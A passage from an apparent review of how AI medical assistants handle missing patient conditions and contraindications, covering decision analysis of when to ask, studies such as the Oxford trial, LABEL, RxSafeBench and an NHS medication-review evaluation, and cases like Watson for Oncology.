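In condition-gated reasoning, a link stays open when one of its conditions is unknown. Parekh and colleagues call this policy "conservative" because it removes a link only if the question contradicts one of its conditions. The policy preserves information, but it is the less cautious choice for the patient. If a doctor asks about a 30-year-old woman with hypertension without mentioning pregnancy, the lisinopril link stays open.

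The model that writes the answer receives the conditions attached to the open links, so it could add "if she isn't pregnant". But it is prompted to give the shortest clinical term, and the longer answer would be wrong under the benchmark's exact-match scoring. CondMedQA can't be used to measure how often this matters because its questions are supposed to name the deciding condition. Researchers could test this by deleting that condition from each question and giving credit only to models that ask about it or give both answers.

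The gate could mark links with unknown conditions as "unknown" and turn those conditions into questions for the user. Closing all such links would be too strict, since few users mention every relevant fact when they ask a question. The gate would then need a way to decide which follow-up questions are worth asking.

### Assume, ask, answer conditionally or withhold

If the 30-year-old woman asks a chatbot which drug is best for her blood pressure, the chatbot can respond in four ways.

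| Response | Example | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume | "Lisinopril is a common first choice." | Dangerous if she is pregnant |
| Ask | "Could you be pregnant?" | Takes time, and she may not know |
| Answer conditionally | "Lisinopril is a common first choice, unless you are or could be pregnant." | She has to notice the condition and act on it |
| Withhold | "Please ask your doctor." | No immediate help, even if lisinopril would suit her |

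The best response depends on how likely the condition is, how much harm it would cause and how much trouble it is to ask. An example with invented numbers shows how these combine. A treatment has a benefit of 1 if a dangerous condition is absent and a harm of 19 if it is present. Withholding the treatment is worth 0. If p is the chance that the condition is present, the average value of treating without asking is:

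(1 − p) × 1 − p × 19 = 1 − 20p

This is zero when p is 5%. Below 5%, treating everyone is better than treating no one, and above 5% it is worse.

By asking a reliable question, the doctor can treat only the patients without the condition, for an average value of 1 − p. If p is 2%, treating without asking is worth 0.60 and asking first is worth 0.98. Asking is therefore worthwhile if its drawbacks, including the delay and the doctor's time, reduce that value by no more than 0.38.

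| Chance the condition is present | Treat without asking | Withhold | Ask first, before the cost of asking | Most the question is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.019 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | −1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | −9.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Asking whether a patient has the condition helps most when, without the answer, treating and not treating look equally good. If the condition is very rare, treating is nearly always right without asking, and if it is very common, few patients could have the treatment even after answering. This is why a doctor would ask a 30-year-old about pregnancy before prescribing lisinopril but wouldn't ask a 68-year-old.

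Unreliable answers lower the value of asking, but not always by much. If one in five people with the condition wrongly answer "no", the value of asking is still about 0.30 when p is 2%.

A safe alternative lowers the value of asking further. If another drug has a benefit of 0.9 for everyone, giving it without asking is better than giving the first drug without asking (0.90 against 0.60). Asking is then worth only about 0.10, because it just identifies the people who could have the slightly better drug.

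A conditional answer leaves readers to check for themselves whether the condition applies. If they all do this correctly, the answer is as valuable as asking them first. If a quarter of the people with the condition overlook the warning, its value falls from 0.98 to about 0.89, which is still much better than assuming. Conditional answers become less practical as the conditions multiply, because an answer with twenty exceptions is as hard to read as a drug label.

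Some conditions are too rare to ask about one at a time. If ten dangerous conditions each have a 0.1% chance of being present and each question has a burden of 0.05, none is worth asking about separately. But one broad question about other diseases and medicines would be worth about 0.19 if it reliably revealed all ten.

### What people leave out when they use a chatbot

All of these responses depend on communication between the chatbot and the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, each received one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions behind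 their choice.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

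When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

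Information went missing at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their scores when given the full scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in only about a third of their final answers, so many had seen a correct suggestion and not used it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, which made the right one hard to pick out. Better questions from the models would have helped mainly with the first loss.

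The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The participants had received the whole scenario, so they had the missing facts, but they may not have realised which details mattered. One participant appears to have withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

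The trial ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it used. Current models may generate better questions, so the trial's percentages probably don't describe them well. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

Their test with simulated patients supports that doubt. Language models playing the patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did. A new model's success with simulated patients would therefore be weak evidence of how it would perform with real ones.

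The trial measured diagnosis and urgency, not whether a treatment suited the patient. People asking about a treatment might leave out even more. Someone with a bad headache has reason to describe it, but someone asking about a blood pressure tablet may see no reason to mention that they lost a kidney years ago.

### Tests of whether models ask

Some benchmarks reward models for asking for missing information. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, including a group on context seeking. In this group, the user may have left out something important, and criteria written by doctors give credit to a reply that asks for it. HealthBench grades only the model's next reply, so it doesn't show whether the user would answer correctly or whether the model would then use the answer.

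Microsoft's MAI-DxO goes further by asking a series of questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the system and its benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case. Another model, the gatekeeper, holds the other findings and reveals each one only when explicitly asked for it. The score depends on the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose possible diagnoses and choose what to ask or test next.

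The latest results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

So AI systems can be very good at seeking missing information when the task requires it. But as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and Microsoft is still planning a hospital study. A gatekeeper that has the case file is also much easier to question than a patient, who may misunderstand the question, forget the answer or not know it.

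The benchmark also makes it obvious that information is missing, since the system starts with only a summary and has to find a diagnosis. A question such as "What is the usual first drug for high blood pressure?" looks complete, so a model will ask about pregnancy or narrowed renal arteries only if it recognises that its default answer depends on them. MAI-DxO's score doesn't measure how often it would do that.

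### Linking a chatbot to the medical record

Some chatbots can now read a user's medical record, which could supply many facts that people forget to mention, such as a past operation, the exact name of a drug or a recent eGFR. The record would have been less useful in many of the Oxford scenarios, where the missing facts included new symptoms that no doctor had yet recorded.

Records also contain mistakes. AJMC (2026) reports on a penicillin allergy study that found the details and high-risk warnings in the allergy section of electronic records were unreliable. This adds to earlier evidence that entries are often incomplete, differ from what patients report, and fail to distinguish intolerances from allergies. A chatbot that relied on such an entry could rule out penicillin for someone who can safely take it.

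The opposite error also occurs. *Patient allergies and electronic health records*, a commentary from AHRQ, a US government agency that works on patient safety, discusses a woman who reported once getting hives after receiving contrast dye. It argues that this reaction should have counted as an allergy, not an intolerance. Even a correct entry may be hard to find because doctors often document allergies in several sections of the record, as Vallamkonda, Ortega and colleagues point out in *Identifying and Reconciling Patients’ Allergy Information Within the Electronic Health Record*.

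Facts also go out of date at different speeds. Inherited genes don't change, but kidney function can decline over months, and a negative pregnancy test from March is weak evidence that a patient isn't pregnant in June. Drug lists usually show what doctors prescribed, so they can miss the ibuprofen that someone buys for sore knees and include tablets that the patient stopped taking long ago.

A record that doesn't mention a condition makes the condition less likely without ruling it out. In the earlier example, the chance of the dangerous condition was 2% and a reliable question was worth 0.38. If the record would show the condition in 70% of the people who have it, the chance after finding no mention is:

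0.02 × 0.3 / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98) ≈ 0.6%

The question is then worth about 0.12. If the record would show the condition in only 30% of them, the chance is about 1.4% and the question is worth about 0.27. The record makes asking less valuable, but a quick question would still be worthwhile either way.

A chatbot can also use the record to ask a more specific question. For example, it could tell the user that their last kidney test was two years ago and ask whether they have had one since. The user can answer this easily and correct the record if needed.

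Sometimes a doctor can't find out whether a patient has a condition from the record or by asking, as with narrowed renal arteries that nobody has scanned. The doctor can still start the drug and check kidney function with a blood test soon afterwards. In the invented example, if such checks reduced the harm from 19 to 3, the break-even chance would rise from 5% to 25%. A chatbot that suggests lisinopril should therefore also mention the blood test.

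## What language models know about conditions and how they apply them

A language model that has information about a patient's condition must still determine how the condition affects treatment. Suppose the 68-year-old's record plainly lists narrowing of both renal arteries, and the model still suggests lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. The model may lack the information that ACE inhibitors can harm such a patient, or it may be able to state this when asked but not use it when choosing a drug.

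The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A model that lacks the fact needs better training text or a document that supplies it. If the model already has the fact, extra documents may not help much, and developers would do better to improve how it reasons about a patient.

### How often texts mention contraindications

Language models are likely to miss facts that few texts contain. In LABEL, a study from November 2026, Rayeed and colleagues randomly chose three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs in the PrimeKG knowledge graph. A program then searched each drug's Wikipedia article and 40 abstracts of medical papers from PubMed for the name of each disease. A broader term, such as "liver disease" for cirrhosis, didn't count. The researchers also searched the FDA labels they found for 472 of the drugs.

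| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio within drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |
| Only the label's indications or contraindications section | 19.1% | 2.6% | 9.85 |

The odds that Wikipedia includes a fact, meaning the share of facts included divided by the share left out, are about 0.26 for indications and 0.11 for contraindications, a ratio of roughly 2.35. Famous drugs have long articles that include more facts of every kind, which could distort a comparison across drugs, so the researchers compared each drug's indications with its own contraindications. Pooling the results gave a ratio of 2.43.

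The gap in PubMed doesn't seem to come from the search method. Half of the abstracts came from searches for side effects and contraindications, yet the share of contraindications named was only 1.2 percentage points higher than with a general search.

Part of the gap arises because PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as indications per drug, and a short article can't include dozens of them. When a drug had three to five indications, Wikipedia articles included 26.1% of them, compared with 12.1% of contraindications when a drug had three to five of those. For lists of 13 or more, the figures were 10.4% and 8.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. More than two-thirds of the sampled contraindications come from lists this long. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for list length, but the headline ratio probably overstates it for drugs with many contraindications.

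### What the graph counts as a contraindication

Only 2.6% of the contraindications in PrimeKG appear in the contraindications sections of drug labels, which is odd because that is where regulators put them. Four annotators read the sections for 50 contraindications that the program had failed to find and confirmed that 45 were absent, so different wording isn't the reason.

Most of the facts that PrimeKG lists as contraindications are mislabeled. The annotators also read a sample of sentences that named one of these diseases. Only 10% to 11% ruled out the drug, while 82% to 83% were warnings, including plain statements that the drug can cause the disease. For example, the graph lists heart attack as a contraindication to the painkiller ketorolac, but the matching sentence warns that painkillers of this type make heart attacks more likely. That side effect is a good reason for caution in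 someone with heart disease, but it doesn't rule out the drug. The graph also lists jaundice in newborn babies as a contraindication to lisinopril, although the drug is approved for hypertension only from age six.

The graph can also be more specific than any label. The label of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin has a boxed warning about myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease. PrimeKG records the fact as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", so the program marked the label as not naming it. Mismatches like this help explain why even whole labels named fewer than a quarter of the facts.

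LABEL therefore measures how often texts mention a drug's risks in general. This is useful because warnings contain many applicability conditions, but it is weaker evidence about strict contraindications, which are rare in every source. When the researchers counted only sentences that forbid the drug, they found 1.1% of the graph's contraindications in Wikipedia and 2.2% in the labels.

### What small models could recall

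Rayeed and colleagues then tested whether models could supply these facts without being given any documents. A model had to complete a sentence such as "X is a drug that must not be given to patients who have" with one of five diseases, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

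| Parameters | Indications | Contraindications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 31.5% | 22.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.7% | 25.3% |
| 3 billion | 45.3% | 24.2% |
| 7 billion | 50.8% | 23.8% |
| 14 billion | 49.8% | 27.2% |

Larger models knew many more indications but hardly any more contraindications. A shortage of contraindications in the training text would explain this, but the evidence is only correlational because the researchers couldn't check that text.

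Scarce text can't be the whole explanation. The largest model scored only 40.0% on contraindications that Wikipedia names, compared with 84.2% on indications that it names. The model did slightly better even on indications that Wikipedia doesn't name (42.9%), though the 40.0% is imprecise because it is based on only 40 contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles open with what a drug treats and mention its risks once, in a long list. Indications are also easier to guess. For example, anyone who knows that a drug is an antibiotic can pick out the one infection among five random diseases.

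Another problem is that the questions ask who must not take a drug, but most of the expected answers come from warnings, so a model that had learned every label perfectly could still reject the expected answer. In a harder version, the wrong options were mostly diseases similar to the right one, and the models could also choose "Not enough information to tell". Qwen2.5-7B chose this for 50.7% of the contraindication questions, and IBM's Granite-3.1-8B for 67.5%. Rayeed and colleagues treat these answers as failures, but some may have been sensible.

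Other evidence suggests that models lack some facts, particularly rare or recent ones. According to the review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training ended.

### Supplying the missing fact

If a model's only problem is that it lacks a fact, giving it a passage that contains the fact should mostly solve the problem. Rayeed and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters an excerpt about each drug from Wikipedia and PubMed. When the excerpt named the right disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. They conclude that models use safety facts just as well as facts about benefits.

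The average scores behind those gains make that conclusion doubtful.

| Questions whose excerpt named the answer | Without the excerpt | With the excerpt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indications | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| Contraindications | 31.3% | 45.6% |

Even when the excerpt named the disease, the models got more than half of the contraindication questions wrong. The excerpt removed about half of the errors on indications but only a fifth of those on contraindications. The models chose "Not enough information to tell" for 41.6% of these contraindication questions. If the excerpt only warned of a risk, it didn't establish that patients must not take the drug, so some errors that look like failures to use an available fact may have been reasonable answers.

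The researchers also tried excerpts from whole FDA labels. On the 135 contraindication questions where the label named the condition, accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 40.0% with the Wikipedia and PubMed excerpts. On the other 211, it fell by 4.9 points. Over all 346 questions, the gain was 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. The excerpts also had an unrealistic advantage because a program cut them around mentions of the right answer, which a real system wouldn't know, although it could search the label for each of the patient's diseases. Rayeed and colleagues recommend searching the whole label, checking whether it names the condition, and, if it doesn't, telling the user which source doesn't mention it.

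A drug database can help more when the question closely matches its entries. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025), Bang, Yoon and colleagues connected GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to a public Korean database of contraindications. They tested the system on 300 questions such as "Can a pregnant woman take Adone tablets?". The right answer was "contraindicated" for half of them.

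| Topic | GPT-4o mini alone | With the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnancy | 52% | 94% |
| Young children | 50% | 92% |
| Pairs of drugs | 51% | 79% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The abstract gives different figures, including 89% for pairs of drugs, but the detailed counts support the table's 79%.

The model alone did no better than guessing, and its other scores suggest it labelled nearly every drug contraindicated. It may not have recognised the drugs, since the questions used Korean brand names. If so, part of the benefit came from learning the drugs' ingredients.

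Even with the database, the system missed 21 of the 50 contraindicated pairs. Each time, it found no supporting entry and therefore classified the pair as not contraindicated, which is the closed-world assumption again. The entries did exist, because all the contraindicated examples came from the database it was searching.

Answering these questions is also much easier than treating a patient, because each question includes both the drug and the condition, and the model only has to determine whether they conflict. A doctor's question usually mentions only the problem to treat, so the model has to recognize without prompting that another condition, such as pregnancy, matters.

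### Choosing a drug in a simulated consultation

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation, with 2,443 simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. In 1,063 of them, the patient has a contraindication to a drug that would otherwise suit them, and in the other 1,380, the patient takes another drug that interacts with it. The model reads the conversation and chooses among an unrelated drug, a drug that treats the problem but is unsafe for this patient, and a drug that is effective and safe.

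| Model | Contraindications | Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4 | 42.9% | 30.4% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Seven of the eight models tested did worse than guessing on interactions. Ignorance of interactions alone wouldn't cause that, because a model that could identify which drugs treat the problem could reject the unrelated drug and would be right about half the time. Either the models favoured the unsafe drug, perhaps because it is the better-known treatment, or the answer key is often wrong.

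The answer key may contain errors because Zhao and colleagues counted a drug as safe if their own database listed no matching contraindication or interaction. A gap in the database could therefore make a dangerous drug the expected answer. A language model wrote the conversations, and GPT-4 scored their quality.

On contraindications, the largest Llama model was barely better than one about a fiftieth of its size. DeepSeek-R1 did best on both parts of the benchmark, possibly because it works through a problem step by step before it answers. That would fit the idea that models have facts they don't use. But the benchmark doesn't include direct questions about whether a drug is contraindicated, so a wrong choice could mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it doesn't use it.

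### Medication reviews of real patients

The best evidence that models fail to use what they know comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). The study tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on patient records from England. The model received each patient's coded diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and had to list any problems with the patient's drugs and propose a specific action without access to a drug reference or guidelines. An experienced clinician judged the output for 277 patients, many of whom the researchers had chosen because their treatment was complicated or risky.

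| Result | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Had a problem that needed action | 206 |
| – model flagged some problem | 206 (100%) |
| – model identified all the problems correctly | 121 |
| – model also proposed a fully correct action | 71 |
| Had no problem that needed action | 71 |
| – model correctly proposed nothing | 59 |
| Fully correct output, with or without a problem | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The model never missed a patient who needed attention, but it was fully right about fewer than half of all patients. It also did worse on patients with more complicated treatment, averaging 0.83 out of 1 for those taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

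The researchers found 178 separate failures and sorted them into five categories. They counted 25 (14%) as factual errors and the other 153 (86%) as failures to consider context.

| Category | Failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence in uncertainty | 51 | Advises stopping a contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether the woman is still pregnant |
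| Protocol vs patient gap | 49 | Treats a blood pressure of 130–140 over 60–80 in an 80-year-old without diabetes as a problem |
| Protocol vs practice gap | 30 | Treats ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, when the patient needs both to make up 3.75 mg |
| Coherent but factually incorrect | 25 | Claims that Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, contains the blood thinner clopidogrel |
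| Process blindness | 23 | Advises stopping amitriptyline at once, when the dose should come down over several weeks |

In the last category, the model had the right goal but pursued it unsafely. One patient had type 2 diabetes, poorly controlled blood sugar and an eGFR of 30, which is at the limit for metformin. The model advised stopping metformin but suggested nothing to replace it.

### The frail 80-year-old

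One patient in the study was an 80-year-old woman whose record listed frailty, kidney disease, heart failure and narrowed heart arteries. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The model flagged all four drugs as missing and recommended restarting them.

Each recommendation rests on a sound general claim, since all four drugs are standard for people with heart disease. The clinician judged the recommendations wrong for this patient and considered stopping the drugs to have been appropriate end-of-life planning. Restarting them might have been right for someone younger and stronger.

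A lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain these errors well. The patient's frailty was in the record, and the prompt included guidance that missing preventive drugs don't call for action in patients who are very frail or have a limited life expectancy. The prompt also included the fact that doctors often combine tablets of different strengths, but the model still flagged the two ramipril tablets as a problem.

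Still, the record didn't give the reason for stopping the drugs, and whether this patient was frail enough for the exception in the prompt is a matter of judgement. A doctor who saw that four heart drugs had been stopped together would probably suspect a deliberate decision, and would find out before restarting any of them. The model's response could at least have included a question about why they were stopped.

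### How many of the failures were failures of reasoning

Normand and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how models apply their knowledge. Cases like this one support that conclusion, but the 86% figure is less reliable than it looks.

Some of the errors came from missing information. The record of a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes listed no insulin, and the model urgently recommended starting it. She must already have been taking it, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, but a hospital supplied it and the family doctor's records didn't show it. A model with better judgement would have inferred this, but a complete record would also have prevented the error.

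In other cases, the model failed to use information it had been given. It warned that a 95-year-old man was taking two ACE inhibitors, ramipril and quinapril. Both were on his medication list, but a note in his record explained that he was taking ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock.

The prompt probably caused some failures too. It required specific, decisive actions and allowed referral to a specialist only if the answer also said what should happen. One of its examples of a good answer began "Stop verapamil immediately". The model gave almost exactly that advice in the study's most dangerous failure, recommending that a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat stop taking verapamil at once. It was right that heart failure is a contraindication to verapamil, but the drug was probably controlling her heart rate, so she needed a safer replacement first.

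The line between factual and contextual errors is also blurred. The model recommended reducing one man's dose of the blood thinner apixaban because of his kidney function, although the guidelines call for this only if the patient is also over 80 or weighs less than 60 kg. The researchers counted this as a failure to consider the patient. When the model applied a lower maximum dose of the antidepressant citalopram to a 49-year-old, they counted it as a factual error. In both cases, the model may simply have recalled the conditions attached to a dosing rule incorrectly.

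A single clinician judged each patient while seeing the model's output, which could have encouraged agreement. The researchers estimated this effect by running the model ten times on the same patients. A typical new run would agree with the clinician about whether action was needed for 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the output the clinician had seen. By the same estimate, a new run would miss about seven of the 206 patients with a problem, so the true sensitivity is probably a little below 100%.

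A clinician also graded how much harm each failure would probably cause if someone followed the advice unchecked. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of failures, mild harm from 43.5%, and moderate harm, which could mean further treatment or permanent damage, from 7.5%. Only the verapamil advice could have caused severe harm, and no failure was likely to kill anyone. This is fairly reassuring, but reviews of long-term medicines offer fewer chances to do serious damage than emergency care does.

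Two other studies had similar results. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* tested four older models on critically ill patients. The models matched drugs correctly with doses and diseases, but didn't consistently assess the individual patient and often gave life-threatening advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, 99% of a model's responses agreed with local guidelines, but 7.8% contained potentially harmful recommendations, so most of the potentially harmful responses must have agreed with the guidelines.

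### How both explanations can be true

LABEL and the NHS study tested different facts, which may explain why their findings about what goes wrong seem to conflict. LABEL drew its facts at random from a graph with tens of thousands of contraindications, many of them obscure. The NHS failures mostly involved common drugs and well-known diseases. A model could easily have learned the usual reasons for stopping a statin but not that ciprofloxacin is dangerous in myasthenia gravis. The NHS model was also more than eight times as large as the biggest model in LABEL.

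A simple formula shows how the two causes combine. Suppose a model gives the right advice only if the record shows the patient's condition (probability r), the model has the relevant fact (k) and it uses that fact (u). If these are independent, then:

chance of right advice = r × k × u

The table uses invented values, with r at 90% and u at 75%. The model has 80% of the facts about common conditions but only 40% of those about rare ones.

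| Improvement | Common conditions | Rare conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 27% |
| Complete records | 60% | 30% |
| Every relevant fact supplied | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Every fact the model has is used | 72% | 36% |

Supplying the facts helps by far the most for rare conditions, while better use of existing knowledge helps slightly more for common ones. Both explanations can therefore be right, and the best remedy depends on which conditions a system most often gets wrong. In practice the factors may not be independent, since a model might be less likely to use a fact that was rare in its training data.

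### An experiment to separate them

None of these studies checked whether a model that gave bad advice had the relevant fact. Researchers could find out by testing the same model on the same condition in four ways.

| Test | What the model receives | What a right answer shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | "Is lisinopril safe for someone with narrowing in both renal arteries?" | It has the fact |
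| Patient case | A record that lists the narrowing, and a request for a blood pressure drug | It uses the fact without a reminder |
| Case with the fact supplied | The same record, plus the warning from the drug label | It can use the fact when it is in view |
| Control | The same record without the narrowing | It doesn't simply avoid lisinopril |

A model that passes the direct question but fails the patient case has the fact and doesn't use it. If it fails both but gets the case right once the warning is supplied, it probably lacked the fact. If it still fails with the warning, retrieval alone won't solve the problem.

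The direct questions would need to include safe combinations, or a model could pass by calling every combination dangerous, as GPT-4o mini seems to have done with the Korean drugs. The researchers would also need to take the conditions from drug labels and separate contraindications from warnings, so that a model isn't marked wrong for reading a label correctly.

The benchmark that Du and colleagues built from intensive care records does part of this, since it supplies the patient's results and the graph's facts separately. But its questions are directly about a conflict, so they don't test whether a model would identify the conflict while choosing a treatment.

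The experiment would be most useful on current models. LABEL, RxSafeBench, the Korean test and the NHS study all used models from August 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. Newer models may well have more of the facts and use them more often, but these results can't show whether knowledge or use has improved more.

The NHS cases would make good test material. Researchers could give a current model the frail 80-year-old's record as it stands, then add a note that her doctors stopped the four drugs because of her frailty. If the model stopped recommending the drugs only once the note was added, the missing reason was a large part of the problem. If it still recommended restarting all four, a fuller record would not have helped her.

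## Harm from ignoring a condition and harm from too much caution

An AI system that ignores a contraindication can harm a patient by recommending something inappropriate (an error of commission), and one that is too cautious can do so by failing to recommend something the patient needs (an error of omission). Developers have to watch for both, because a change that reduces one can easily increase the other.

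### A cancer drug for a patient with severe bleeding

In July 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations about Watson for Oncology, software that recommended cancer treatments. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), one case in the presentations was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Gizmodo reports that Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that limits a tumour's blood supply and can cause fatal bleeding.

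The general claim behind this advice is true. Genentech's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the US label for the bevacizumab brand Avastin, lists the drug with chemotherapy as a first treatment for some advanced lung cancers, but only those of the non-squamous type. Serious or fatal bleeding in the lungs occurred in 31% of patients with the squamous type who received bevacizumab and chemotherapy, compared with 4% of those with the non-squamous type and none of the patients on chemotherapy alone.

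Memorial Sloan Kettering, the cancer hospital that helped to train Watson, said it believed the recommendation came from system testing and did not go to a real patient. The case therefore documents unsafe advice but no injury. According to the presentations, the fault lay in the training, which used a small number of invented cases and reflected the preferences of one or two doctors. The hospital defended the use of invented cases, saying that old records don't always reflect the newest standards of care. The small set of cases may have included few patients with severe bleeding, but it isn't clear from the reports why Watson made this particular mistake. IBM said it had since improved the software, with 11 releases in the previous year.

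An older Avastin label on the FDA website has a boxed warning against giving the drug to patients who have serious bleeding or have recently coughed up blood. According to OptumRx (2019), the boxed warning was removed on 20 June 2019. The label revised in September 2022 has only "None" under contraindications and lists bleeding under warnings and precautions. A program that checked only the contraindications section would not flag Watson's advice.

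A program that read the warnings for bevacizumab would still have to interpret them. The warnings are against giving the drug to anyone who has recently coughed up half a teaspoon or more of blood, and for stopping it in patients who develop severe bleeding. They don't separately cover starting it in someone who already has severe bleeding elsewhere, such as in the stomach. A doctor would see that a reason to stop the drug is also a reason not to start it, but a program that looked for an exact match might not flag that patient.

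### Low-fat advice for people with pancreatic cancer

In January 2026 *The Guardian* published an investigation of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The newspaper ran health searches and sent the summaries to charities and medical experts. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and warned that it could leave patients too unwell for treatment, according to a Search Engine Journal article about the investigation.

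Limiting some fats is common advice for the general public, mainly to prevent heart disease over many years. For people with pancreatic cancer, weight loss is a more urgent problem. The pancreas makes enzymes that digest food, especially fat, and a tumour can reduce or block the supply, so patients absorb less of what they eat. The resulting weight loss can make them too weak for surgery or chemotherapy. Cutting out fat makes it worse, because fat has more than twice as many calories per gram as protein or carbohydrate. Patients who have trouble digesting fat can often take enzyme capsules with meals.

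The investigation also found a claim that is wrong for everyone. A summary listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A fact-checker could catch this error without knowing anything about the reader. The error in the dietary advice is harder to catch because similar sentences are correct on many other health pages.

Google disputed the findings, saying that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice, and that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful. That may well be true, but healthy-eating advice from a reputable source may not suit someone with pancreatic cancer. Stuff (2026) reports that Google later turned off AI Overviews for certain medical searches.

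The reports don't identify anyone harmed by following the advice, but even a rare error could reach many people. *Search Engine Journal* cites an analysis of 146 million search results in which 44.1% of medical searches produced an AI Overview. *The Guardian* found that repeating a search could produce a different summary, so a search that returns a correct answer once may return a wrong one later.

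### NOHARM: most severe errors were omissions

Cases like these get attention because someone can point to the bad sentence. When advice is missing, there is no sentence to point to, so researchers need a list of what a good answer should have included. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark around such lists in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and greatly expanded it in 2026.

The study took 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford through the electronic health record. Details were changed to protect the patients' identities. Each case had a list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, with 4,249 options in all. Three doctors rated every option from 1 to 9.

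- An option rated 7 or higher is appropriate, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- An option rated 3 or lower is inappropriate, and recommending it is an error of commission.
- An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated the potential harm as severe.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Nivolumab is a standard treatment for her cancer, but her earlier reaction makes another routine infusion unsafe.

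The main results cover 20 general language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical documents before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

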